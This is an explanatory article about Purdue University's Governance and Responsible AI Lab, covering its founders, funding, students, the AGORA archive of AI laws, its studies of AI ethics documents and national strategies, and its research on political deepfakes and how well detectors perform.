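# GRAIL, Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab

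## The lab, its directors and its students

The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) is a research group at Purdue University in West Lafayette, Indiana. Two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, founded it in 2022 and still direct it. Its members study AI governance, meaning how governments, companies, professional bodies and civil society try to understand, regulate or manage artificial intelligence. They build labelled collections of AI laws and of political deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered with AI), and run experiments on how citizens and officials respond to AI. The lab is part of the Department of Political Science, in the College of Liberal Arts, and takes most of its methods from that discipline.

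GRAIL defines governance more broadly than public policy or politics, and counts companies, industry bodies, media watchdogs and even individuals among those who govern. By this definition, a bank's internal rules for its credit models are AI governance, as is an act of Congress. GRAIL uses "responsibility" to mean the social, ethical, policy and legal implications of a technology for people or the natural world, whereas in ordinary English the word suggests that somebody has to answer for a decision. GRAIL's definition leaves open who that should be. These definitions exclude very little, so the lab narrows its scope through its choice of projects, which often concern schools, policing, misinformation and the future of work.

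### The directors

Daniel Schiff came to AI through philosophy. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a philosophy degree from Princeton in 2012, with a thesis called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, then a master's in social policy from the University of Pennsylvania and four years at the Philadelphia Education Fund, a non-profit. He earned a doctorate in public policy from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2022, with a dissertation on the actors and issues that set the agenda of US AI policy. While a student, he was secretary of the group that wrote IEEE 7010, an engineering standard on AI and human well-being.

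In 2022 and 2023, on leave from Purdue, he worked at JP Morgan Chase as the bank's first responsible AI lead. He had already published work in 2020 and 2021 on the gap between AI principles and company practice.

Before she studied AI, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied how citizens communicate with their government and when officials respond. According to GRAIL's *Kaylyn J. Schiff*, she worked as a teacher and school administrator before her doctorate in political science at Emory University. Her dissertation, *The Digital Citizen*, examined how technology affects public participation and government responsiveness, and won a 2023 American Political Science Association prize for the best dissertation in public administration. She came to AI as another technology that comes between citizens and the state, for example in policing and public services. Kaylyn Schiff (2024) also lists a postdoctoral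 year at Yale in 2022–23, so both founders also held posts elsewhere during the lab's first academic year.

Purdue's trustees approved the promotion of Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff to associate professor of political science on April 10, 2026, effective August 17, according to Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026). Purdue University's *Political Science Directory* lists both with the new title, but other Purdue pages are not fully updated. Purdue University's *Daniel Schiff* has "Associate Professor" in the heading and "Assistant Professor" in the text below it, and the lab's profile of Kaylyn Schiff still lists her as an assistant professor.

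GRAIL's founders justify the lab by arguing that many of the best-known university centres on AI concentrate on technical research or international competition and neglect AI's effects within a country, in its schools, courts and workplaces. Daniel Schiff made the same case in Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, where he also listed security among the other centres' priorities.

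This claim has some merit, but the founders don't support it with a survey of such centres, and the AI Now Institute had already begun work on the social implications of AI at New York University in 2017. It seems easier to defend the narrower claim that few groups were bringing the theories and experiments of political science to domestic AI policy in 2022. GRAIL also counts its researchers among the earliest scholars of AI policy and ethics, with work going back to the 2000s. For Daniel Schiff, that date refers to his undergraduate studies. His first listed journal article on AI, about how doctors should explain AI to patients, appeared in 2019.

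### Size, money and partners

In February 2024 GRAIL said it had over 40 faculty, students and affiliates from six universities, a figure that covers a network more than a staff. Besides the directors, GRAIL's older *People* list includes two core faculty members at Purdue, the political scientist Tyler Girard and the philosopher J.P. Messina. The other faculty on the list work elsewhere: a criminologist in South Carolina, a political scientist in Utah, a labour researcher in Virginia and a management scientist in Halifax, Canada. GRAIL's *Our History* puts the number of faculty at more than a dozen, also from six universities.

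The largest grant on Daniel Schiff's list is $972,000 from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, for a 2024–25 study of police reform. About a quarter of that goes to Purdue, according to GRAIL's *Industry and Civil Society Engagement*. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, granted $184,374 for work on police administrative data. Neither project has AI in its title. The largest research grant with AI in its title is $210,000 from the National Science Foundation for 2025–28, for work on forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, which Schiff leads with a colleague at Virginia Commonwealth University. Purdue itself paid $175,000 for a postdoctoral fellow.

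The databases that outsiders know the lab for have had little funding by comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave $5,000 for the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID), GRAIL's collection of politically important fake images and videos. A Purdue fellowship of $25,000 supported AI SHARE, a collection of survey questions about AI. GRAIL also mentions over $10 million, but that includes applications still under way in 2024, so it is not a measure of income.

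GRAIL and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) together built AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a labelled collection of AI laws, regulations and standards that CSET hosts. CSET is the kind of security-minded centre from which GRAIL's founders distinguish their own. Other ties are looser and harder to assess. GRAIL's *Our Policy Engagement* mentions a workshop on AI governance with Indiana legislators and advice on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but gives no details of what came of either.

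The lab's best-known affiliation is with the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it joined in February 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards, had set up the consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, including the largest AI developers, so membership was no great distinction in itself, but GRAIL reports having people on all the working groups.

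In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" and putting more weight on American competitiveness. GRAIL now lists the renamed center as a partner and still describes itself as a member of the consortium, under the old name. It does not say what the consortium has done since the change, or name any standard or guideline that the lab's members helped write there.

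### How the research works

Most of what the lab publishes takes one of two forms, a labelled collection or an experiment, and a few terms recur in both.

An AI incident is a recorded event in which the use of an AI system is linked to harm or possible harm. Somebody has to notice the event and write it down, so a rising count of incidents may mean more harm or only more attention, and nobody can tell which from a collection of incidents alone.

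A codebook is a written set of rules for labeling documents or events, so that different people label them the same way. Suppose the label is "requires a human to review the AI's decision". The codebook has to specify whether the label applies to a law that only encourages review, or to one that requires review only on appeal. To test the rules, two people label the same items separately and compare their results. Raw agreement can overstate how well the rules work, because some agreement happens by chance. If each coder gives the label to 10% of laws at random, they will agree on 82% of laws (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report a corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders in this example agreed on 91% of laws, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5,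 meaning they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In a survey experiment, the researchers randomly show respondents different information. Half might read that a city uses software to sort residents' complaints, while the other half read the same text with an added sentence saying that an employee checks every decision. Because the groups are assigned at random, they are alike on average in age, party, trust in government and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the added sentence. The design is good for identifying causes but less realistic, since people answer minutes after reading a short text, and what they tell a survey may differ from what they would do at a city office.

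Different surveys use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, that is, relative to how widely answers normally vary:

effect = (average of the group with the extra information − average of the group without it) / standard deviation of the answers

If trust runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the extra sentence lifts the average from 50 to 55, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. By the widely used benchmarks of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, so the two groups' answers would still overlap heavily. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations either way, so the experiment would easily detect an effect of 0.2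 but usually miss one of 0.05.

### Students

Undergraduates do much of the work on the collections. In *About*, Daniel Schiff says he has worked with more than 100 students, postdoctoral researchers and project affiliates through GRAIL and related collaborations. He credits 31 contributors on PDID, 26 on AGORA and 23 on AI SHARE, some of them on more than one project. These totals cover several years, so they are consistent with the figure of 40 at one point in 2024.

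According to GRAIL's *Student Opportunities*, undergraduates can join through a research project, a course, a fellowship (from Purdue's Office of Undergraduate Research, for instance) or an approved independent study. Graduate students can join as co-authors or research assistants, sometimes with temporary funding. The lab awards no degrees, but Purdue offers the courses, including "Technology, AI, and Ethics in Public Policy and Public Administration" and "Local to Global Governance of Data, AI, and Emerging Technology", and an online master's in AI with a major in management and policy. Daniel Schiff has taught the first of these courses and another called "AI, Power, & Society". Some GRAIL students have also held fellowships at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit partner.

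Work on a database of this kind generally has three stages. Someone first screens candidate items and removes those that do not belong, such as a bill that mentions AI once in a list. Someone then reads each remaining item and labels it by the codebook. Finally, a second person checks the labels, and disagreements are discussed or lead to a clearer rule. GRAIL's profiles of its undergraduates include three who label items for AI SHARE. Urjit Aich, a second-year student of computer science and mathematics, collects and codes data from abstracts. Anya Popa and Shreya Venkat also code for the project; one studies AI and political science, and the other studies computer science and economics.

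Yu Lu joined GRAIL as a researcher on AI SHARE while an economics undergraduate in a joint programme of Purdue and China Agricultural University. In 2024 Lu co-authored a poster about the project at the California Institute of Technology, and Sadavarte (2024), in *Daniel Schiff and Yu Lu*, interviewed Lu and Schiff, Lu's supervisor, for Purdue's journal of undergraduate research. The dataset, with Lu among its seven authors, and a workshop talk at Carnegie Mellon University followed in 2025. Schiff's publication list has no journal article co-authored by Lu, but authorship of a public dataset is substantial credit for an undergraduate. Lu went on to a master's programme at the University of Pennsylvania and to doctoral study at Purdue.

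Ogadinma Enwereazu, a doctoral student in political science, co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced AGORA and presented an analysis of national AI policymaking at a conference that autumn. In 2025 she presented work on how US legislation treats autonomous weapons, a subject close to her interest in security.

She also writes for the "AI Policy Corner", a series of short public briefs by members of the AGORA team. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit founded in 2018, publishes the series, and Schiff puts the readership at more than 17,000 subscribers. Enwereazu's piece on Colorado's deepfake law appeared in April 2025. In June, Vedant Thakur, an undergraduate in AI and philosophy, published one on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

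The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Policy Corner* includes five more briefs from September to November 2025, four of them by undergraduates. Ruth Sugiarto, who studies computer engineering, compared state laws on AI and mental health, and Tejasvi Nallagundla compared how openly OpenAI and Anthropic govern themselves. The series was still running in May 2026, when it published a doctoral student's brief on Australia. Writing them takes much the same skill as labelling, close reading of a legal text, along with the harder job of explaining that text to people who will never read it.

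There is little evidence of how the lab's students fare later. Schiff names eight former mentees and their later positions, but he presents them as highlights from more than a hundred, so they do not show how the typical student fared. Three are now on university faculties, including Christina Walker, who worked on PDID and went to the University of Georgia. Four hold postdoctoral posts, two of them at Harvard. The eighth, Lu, is the only one who started as an undergraduate. Some of the eight took their doctorates elsewhere, with Schiff on the dissertation committee. Nobody has published outcomes for all the students or a comparison with similar students who never joined the lab.

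## Studies and databases of AI ethics documents, strategies and laws

Daniel Schiff collected and labelled documents about AI as a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. A study of ethics documents, an engineering standard and a study of national AI strategies date from those years. All three projects began before GRAIL existed, so they are his work with colleagues elsewhere, not the lab's. AGORA, the archive of AI laws, came later, and the lab shares it with Georgetown's CSET.

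### Ethics documents from governments, companies and NGOs

From 2016 onwards, many governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) published AI ethics principles. Most scholars who reviewed them looked for common ground and reduced them to five to ten shared principles. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) also examines their differences. It covers 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019 and selected from 224 candidates. Each had to be available in English and state an organisation's own position on AI ethics in general, which excluded academic papers, laws and texts on a single technology such as self-driving cars.

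Their codebook had 25 ethics topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle or a developed discussion, such as a definition with a recommendation. Two people coded each document separately, and the team then spent more than 40 hours settling differences. Schiff was one of the two coders for every document, which kept the standard steady but also means that any quirk in his reading affects the whole collection.

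| Sector | Documents | Topics covered, of 25 | Average score per topic | Average pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54 | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 |
| NGO | 32 | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 |
| Private | 26 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 14 |

Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability scored highest overall, much as earlier reviewers had found. Beyond these topics, governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, while NGOs gave more space than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies ranked trust relatively high, along with problems such as bias that engineers can hope to fix through better design. More than half of the public-sector documents examined how a particular law applies to AI, compared with about a third of those from NGOs and a fifth of those from companies.

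Schiff and his co-authors suggest that some companies may have been signalling concern more than acting on it. The table gives some support to another explanation, which is that a 14-page document has room for fewer topics than a 40-page one. The team allowed for length when scoring how fully a document treated a topic, but not when counting topics. When they left out absent topics, the average score was between 1.5 and 1.63 in all three sectors, so companies raised fewer topics but treated them about as fully as the other sectors did. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues made the data public in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so others can rerun the comparison with length taken into account.

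The team also considered coding whether organisations proposed any way to monitor or evaluate what they promised, but dropped the category because such proposals were so rare.

### IEEE 7010 and the gap between principles and practice

Schiff wrote two papers with Aladdin Ayesh and others, in 2020 and 2021, on the "principles to practices gap", the difficulty a product team has in working out what to do from a principle like "AI should benefit society". IEEE 7010, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in May 2020, is an attempt to close part of this gap. Schiff was secretary of the group that wrote it, and Ayesh was a member.

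The standard sets out an assessment made up of five activities, which Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues describe in detail in *IEEE 7010*.

1. The company writes down what the tutor does, who will use it and whom else it might affect. It then interviews pupils, teachers, parents and administrators about the effects they see or expect.
2. It picks indicators of well-being from a list of twelve domains, such as education, work and mental health, and records where each one comes from and why it fits. Here it might choose pupils' satisfaction with school and teachers' working hours.
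3. It measures these before the tutor arrives and again afterwards, both for users and for similar people who don't use it.
4. It analyses the results and changes the product. If satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.4 out of 10 among users, but from 6.0 to 6.3 among similar pupils without the tutor, at most about 0.1 of the gain looks like the tutor's doing.
5. It repeats the process, with better indicators and data each time.

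The comparison in the fourth step is also the weakest part of the method. Schools that buy a tutor may differ from those that don't, and a difference of 0.1 could easily come from a new head teacher. The article acknowledges that it is hard to tie changes in well-being to one product, and calls for good-faith efforts to improve the methods. The standard also doesn't specify what a company must do about a bad result. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which is stricter than a guide but looser than a full standard, and companies adopt it voluntarily.

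Purdue has described IEEE 7010 as "the first AI ethics standard", but that is too broad. Schiff and his co-authors, who helped write the standard, called it one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI, and the first to deal explicitly with well-being. They also say it was the first standard published in IEEE's own AI ethics series.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the standard. In 2020 the authors knew of no case studies, but the document was only a few months old. IEEE (2020) still lists the standard as active, and the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry for it, *IEEE 7010-2020*. These listings make the standard easier to find, but they don't show that any company has carried out the assessment or changed a product because of it.

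### Education in national AI strategies

For *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, Schiff (2021) read 24 national AI strategies, almost 1,500 pages published between mid-2016 and early 2020. He found the same economic emphasis in their treatment of education that he had found in government ethics documents. "Education for AI" means teaching people so that a country has enough AI engineers, adaptable workers and an informed public. "AI for education" means using AI in schools, for example in tutoring programs or software that predicts which pupils will drop out.

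All 24 strategies covered some form of education for AI, and 22 called for training more AI experts, but only nine discussed using AI in education in any depth. Schiff also checked their coverage of health care, to see whether they treated every sector simply as a source of skills and money for AI. At least 21 discussed using AI in health care.

Most of the strategies had sections on AI ethics in general, but they hardly mentioned the ethics of AI in classrooms. Schiff tried to code for it and gave up because mentions were too rare to form a category. India proposed predicting which students would drop out and automating teacher transfers. Both ideas raise questions about who sees the predictions and what happens when the software is wrong about someone.

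Schiff argues that governments saw education as a means to economic competitiveness, and that this view crowded out others. He also says policymakers may never have heard much about AI in schools, and it is impossible to tell from the strategies which explanation is right. He coded the documents alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. But he used only seven broad categories, and a few debatable labels could not explain a gap between 9 and 21 documents out of 24.

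The finding is dated, since the strategies came out before chatbots reached classrooms. Governments have since written plans specifically for AI in schools. Getting Smart's *From Compliance to Coherence* describes tools and teacher training in Estonia and Singapore, and curriculum mandates in China and the United Arab Emirates. The economic motive seems to remain. Future of Being Human's *US and China Vie for AI Leadership in K-12 Education* finds a clear focus on long-term global economic influence in both the US and Chinese plans.

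In 2025 Schiff and three co-authors published a study of AI literacy, roughly how well people understand AI, among university students in Germany, the UK and the US. They also developed AILIT-S, a short test of AI literacy. In the terms of his earlier paper, this is research on education for AI.

### AGORA

Most AI principles and strategies are not binding, but by the early 2020s legislatures and agencies were producing a growing number of binding rules. Several organisations tracked these rules, though often without explaining how they chose documents or offering data that researchers could download. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) presented a collection meant to fix both problems. Seven of the paper's eleven authors were at Georgetown and four at Purdue. Teams at Georgetown's CSET maintain the archive, according to *ETO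 AGORA*, a page by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that publishes it. Students at both universities have done much of the labelling.

AGORA includes only laws, standards and other written rules that deal with AI "directly and substantively", whether they concern building, releasing or using AI systems. A law on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence", but a bill that mentions AI only in its opening findings does not. AGORA excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because it predates modern AI, though a federal guideline applying that act to discriminatory software would qualify. These limits keep the collection to a manageable size, but an employer can't rely on AGORA alone to find out which laws govern its hiring software, since general laws on discrimination, contracts and negligence may matter more than anything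 written about AI.

Each document can receive any of 77 codes, in five groups.

| Group | What the codes record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely | Bias |
| Harms | Damage that the rules aim to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | What the rules require, encourage or set up | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards and penalties | Access to business opportunities |
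| Application domains | Sectors that the rules address | Transportation |

Newcomers are most likely to confuse risks with harms. For example, bias in a lending model is a risk factor, while the money a rejected applicant loses is a harm. Arnold and colleagues adapted the risk codes from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The harm codes come from categories that CSET built for recording AI incidents, which GRAIL's database of political deepfakes also uses. The team developed the codes for governance strategies, the largest group, during the first months of labelling. All the authors worked at US institutions, and they acknowledge that people elsewhere might have written a different list.

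#### One law's path through the archive

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, a huge law that sets US defence policy and in recent years has contained scattered provisions on AI. A screener who finds the act on Congress.gov treats it as a "package", splitting the relevant material into separate records and leaving the rest unlabelled. Each record has a title, a date and the official text.

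Suppose one of these records requires the Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for bringing AI into the department's operations, much like an example in the codebook. An annotator reads the whole text and decides whether each of the 77 codes applies. "Evaluation" applies because the provision requires measurement, and the code for defence would apply too. "Bias" does not apply, even if the annotator thinks good metrics would expose biased systems, because annotators code only what the text states or clearly implies. A second annotator then reads the full text and discusses any disagreements with the first, and the project's leaders settle those that remain. A script then adds the record to the public site.

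This procedure means that a single act can produce many records, so the number of documents in AGORA is not a number of laws.

One person alone screens the documents before the two readers label those that pass. The readers will probably notice a document that was wrongly let in, but nobody rechecks one that was wrongly rejected. Arnold and colleagues hoped to add a second screener if they had the capacity. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* also describes a newer shortcut, in which software drafts the summaries and the site flags those that nobody has reviewed yet.

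#### How consistent the labels are

To test the labelling, the team gave the same 21 documents to two pairs, each with an annotator and a second reader, and compared their finished labels. This is more useful than comparing two first readers because it covers everything that happens between screening and publication. Arnold and colleagues report an overall agreement score of 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, with scores for individual codes ranging from 0.43 to 1.

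AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but it assumes much less chance agreement when a label is rare. For the two coders in the earlier example, whose kappa was 0.5, chance agreement under AC1 would be only 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and their AC1 would be 0.89. AGORA's codes are mostly rare, with a median of 8 out of 77 per document. AC1 is a defensible choice because agreement that a rare label doesn't apply adds little to kappa, but the 0.83 isn't directly comparable to a kappa score.

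The published figures are also probably mislabeled. The team reports 91.4 on a related measure, Guilford's G, with a low of 71.4. For yes-or-no labels AC1 can't be lower than G, but the reported AC1 of 0.83 is. The numbers make sense if 91.4 is the percentage of decisions on which the pairs agreed and 0.83 is G, which is twice the agreement minus one (2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43). If so, the pairs agreed on about 91% of decisions overall and, for the code with the lowest agreement, on 15 of the 21 documents.

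The labels are reliable enough to show broad patterns, but some codes are much less reliable than others. With only 21 documents, changing one decision moves a code's agreement by almost five percentage points, so the scores for individual codes are rough. A researcher whose argument depends on one of the weaker codes would benefit from rereading those documents.

#### Growth and coverage

In July 2024 AGORA had 168 fully labelled documents, and another 278 had passed screening and were waiting for labels. The paper's abstract gives a launch total of over 330, presumably by counting some of the unfinished ones. Library Learning Space (2024) reported that the archive had left its test phase that December. CSET now says the collection has more than 1,000 documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory updates it about once a month. Its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) was at version 1.24 in January, and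 version 1.30 came out in June. The collection grows partly because of new lawmaking and partly because annotators are working through a backlog, so its growth doesn't measure how fast governments are regulating AI.

CSET has brought in two more partners, the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the EncyclopAIdia team at Carnegie Mellon University. They and GRAIL will find, screen and label documents, while CSET continues to host the site and data.

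Coverage is deepest for US federal law, where the team began. Of the 168 documents labelled by July 2024, 140 were federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The team describes the archive as complete for relevant federal laws and regulations enacted from 2020 to 2023, so trends within that group are worth taking seriously. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), CSET analysts have used the archive to study 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, although that figure may count several sections of one act separately. A similar count for China or the European Union would mostly reflect how many documents the annotators had labelled. Documents in languages other than English are harder to include, and no archive of texts can capture unwritten practices, such as what a company's engineers expect of each other.

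#### MIT's map of the contents

The MIT group has used AGORA to study which AI risks governments are writing about. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with CSET on more than 950 documents. According to CSET's publication of the same title, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the rest. They have since extended the work to a snapshot of AGORA from March 23, 2026.

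In the newer map, the most widely covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Few documents cover the welfare of AI systems, risks from interactions between them, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power or environmental harm. Privacy and transparency also ranked high in the ethics documents of 2016 to 2019, though the two projects used different labels and studied different kinds of text.

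The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk whenever the document contains language about governance. Nearly every document in an archive of AI rules contains such language, so the high rank of "governance failure" is the least trustworthy item on the list. Six documents are also very few for choosing a model, and the initiative was still working on a systematic validation when it published the 2026 map. The low ranks look safer, because a model that overcounts coverage is more likely to miss a gap than to report a false one.

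Many of the documents in AGORA are not in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of those the model classed as "hard law" (binding rules, or bills proposing them) had been enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. A count of AGORA documents on privacy, for example, includes many failed bills, which anyone who wants to know what the law requires has to filter out.

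## Political deepfakes and false claims of deepfakes

Political fakes include deepfakes, which are made with AI, and cheapfakes, which mislead through simple editing such as cropping or splicing. People may believe either kind, and once they know fakes are common, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. GRAIL collects political fakes in a database, and its directors have run experiments on these false denials.

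### The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

Databases of AI incidents (events that link an AI system to harm or possible harm) work best when the harm has one visible cause, such as a robot that injures a worker. Harm from political misinformation rarely does. A voter may see hundreds of misleading posts over several months, along with replies and corrections, and nobody can tell which of them changed her mind. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) therefore proposed, in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, to study such incidents with the tools of political science, which already has theories of how framing, partisanship and timing affect opinion. Misinformation researchers also knew little about the fakes that reached the public, because many of their studies tested fakes that they had made themselves.

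The team began collecting incidents in June 2023, including some from as early as 2017. They started from news reports about prominent fakes and followed the links to further articles and posts. According to *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), researchers now check five social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts because the platforms' algorithms may show each different content. They also add fakes from other collections, such as PolitiFact's. Two people code each incident, and a third settles persistent disagreements.

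The fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon in 2023 shows what the coding involves. Under the published categories, its entry might look like this:

| Variables | What coders record | Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | Format, link, summary | Image of an explosion near the Pentagon |
| Social media | Views, likes, comments, shares | Counts for the main post |
| Source and sharer | Who made it, who spread it | Maker unclear; spread by "verified" Twitter accounts |
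| Target | Who is shown, any response | US Department of Defense |
| Verification | Presented as real or fake, visible flaws, outside checks | Presented as real; news reports identify it as fake |
| Context and content | Harm depicted, apparent goal | Violence and property damage; goal unclear |
| Real-world connections | Related events, reported harm | Financial loss |
| Politics and policy | Sector, framing, narrative | Public safety and military; no obvious villain |

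The detail about verified accounts comes from a CNN headline cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026). Walker and colleagues mention the financial loss, a dip in the US stock market. The codebook records the harm an image depicts separately from the harm it causes because the two can differ, as they do here. The goal is harder to code, since a prank and an attempt to move share prices could produce the same picture. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that such labels involve subjective judgment but report no measure of how often coders agree. They also call the Pentagon fake a "video" in one passage and an "image" in another.

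PDID consists mostly of English-language material from the United States that had already attracted attention. It left out audio at first, and it excludes highly incendiary sexual or violent content. It therefore can't show how common political fakes are, which would require a sample of everything people share, including real images. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) provides such a sample for X, Bluesky and Reddit, where about 5.6% of shared images were deepfakes. Most were benign or unrelated to politics, and they drew fewer views than real images.

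PDID held 939 images and 502 videos in October 2025. A year later, *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,059 political deepfake videos in PDID. Some of that growth probably comes from better searching.

Researchers elsewhere also use the database. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues combined it with fact-checkers' files and Google Alerts in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026), collecting 231 fakes from the months around the 2024 US election. They found that spikes in new fakes came before key election events. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because all six spike days fell in a single burst between August 14 and 20, around the start of the Democratic convention. Those six days account for 149 of the 231 fakes.

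### Four types of political fake

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts a sample of PDID fakes about the 2024 presidential election by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject.

| Type | Realistic | Portrayal | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Hostile | 11.6% | A fabricated affair or illegal deal |
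| Glowfake | Yes | Favourable | 10.1% | A powerful speech that the politician never gave |
| Foefake | No | Hostile | 34.8% | An opponent as Darth Vader |
| Fanfake | No | Favourable | 43.5% | A candidate as a superhero |

In total, 78.3% of the fakes were unrealistic, so few of their viewers are likely to have mistaken them for real footage. Wack and colleagues report a sample of 70, but their percentages match counts of 8, 7, 24 and 30, which add up to 69, so they may have left one fake unclassified.

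The 69 are not a random sample. Journalists have more reason to report a deceptive fake than a silly one, which would inflate the share of darkfakes, but the most convincing darkfakes may go unnoticed, which would lower it. Even in a random sample of 69, eight darkfakes would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 21%. Wack and colleagues also found that creators were no more likely to make darkfakes with newer tools than with traditional editing, but with only eight darkfakes, they could have detected only a very large difference.

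Darkfakes are rare, but one convincing darkfake may do more damage than thirty deepfakes that show politicians as superheroes. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal hurt politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks reduced the damage.

Wack and colleagues argue that unrealistic fakes can also have an effect, through humour and association. Some fanfakes, for instance, used P'Nut, a squirrel that animal control had put down, to rally support for Donald Trump. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* offers indirect support for this view. It reports on an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes lowered viewers' opinion of a politician even when the viewers realised they were fake, though most of the effect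 was temporary. However, the American participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, which is very different from a picture of an opponent as Darth Vader.

### How well detectors work on political fakes

Lin and colleagues, who include Walker and Daniel Schiff, tested deepfake detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from PDID, whereas many laboratories use fakes that researchers generated for the purpose. Ten professional labellers judged each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and political context.

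The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake item a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Group | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 74.78% | 73.67% |
| Detectors from a US government programme | 57.23% | 65.95% |
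| Commercial tools | 96.15% | 77.98% |
| Paid general-purpose AI models | 96.63% | 85.28% |

GPT-5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, had the highest score in both columns. A tool with a high AUC can still make poor decisions, because they also depend on the cutoff above which an item is called fake. Hive Moderation had the best AUC of the three commercial video tools, but at the standard cutoff it labeled about two-thirds of the fake videos as real.

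Lin and colleagues also compared the detectors with a rule that labels every item as fake. The rule cannot distinguish real items from fake ones, but it is right most of the time because most items in the set are fake. Four of the nine commercial image tools were more accurate than the rule, but none of the three video tools were.

The paper's image counts are inconsistent. It lists 214 fake and 18 genuine images, so calling every image fake would be right 92% of the time, and only one commercial tool would beat that. But a free model that reportedly called everything fake scored 86.2%, which implies 200 fake and 32 genuine images. With so few genuine images on either count, a single one can shift a tool's AUC by three to six percentage points, so the ranking of the leading tools means little. The gap between the best academic and commercial image detectors is too large for this to explain,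 although the academic tools that need a face skipped items without one.

The labels and the detectors also measure slightly different things. The team counted cheapfakes and memes as fake, but asked the general-purpose models for the probability that an item was AI-generated. A model that correctly judged a Photoshopped picture to contain no AI would lose points. The paid models may also have had an unfair advantage, since some can search the web and journalists had already debunked many of these fakes. Their scores may not hold for new fakes.

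Video also proved difficult in later tests. Cakiroglu and colleagues generated 10,800 clips of invented politicians and mixed them with real political footage. Published detectors, already trained on general video, reached AUCs of only 44.8% to 78.1%. They also flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real footage, though they were set to flag 5%. The researchers' own detector reached 94.1%, so better training can help a good deal, at least on clips from known generators.

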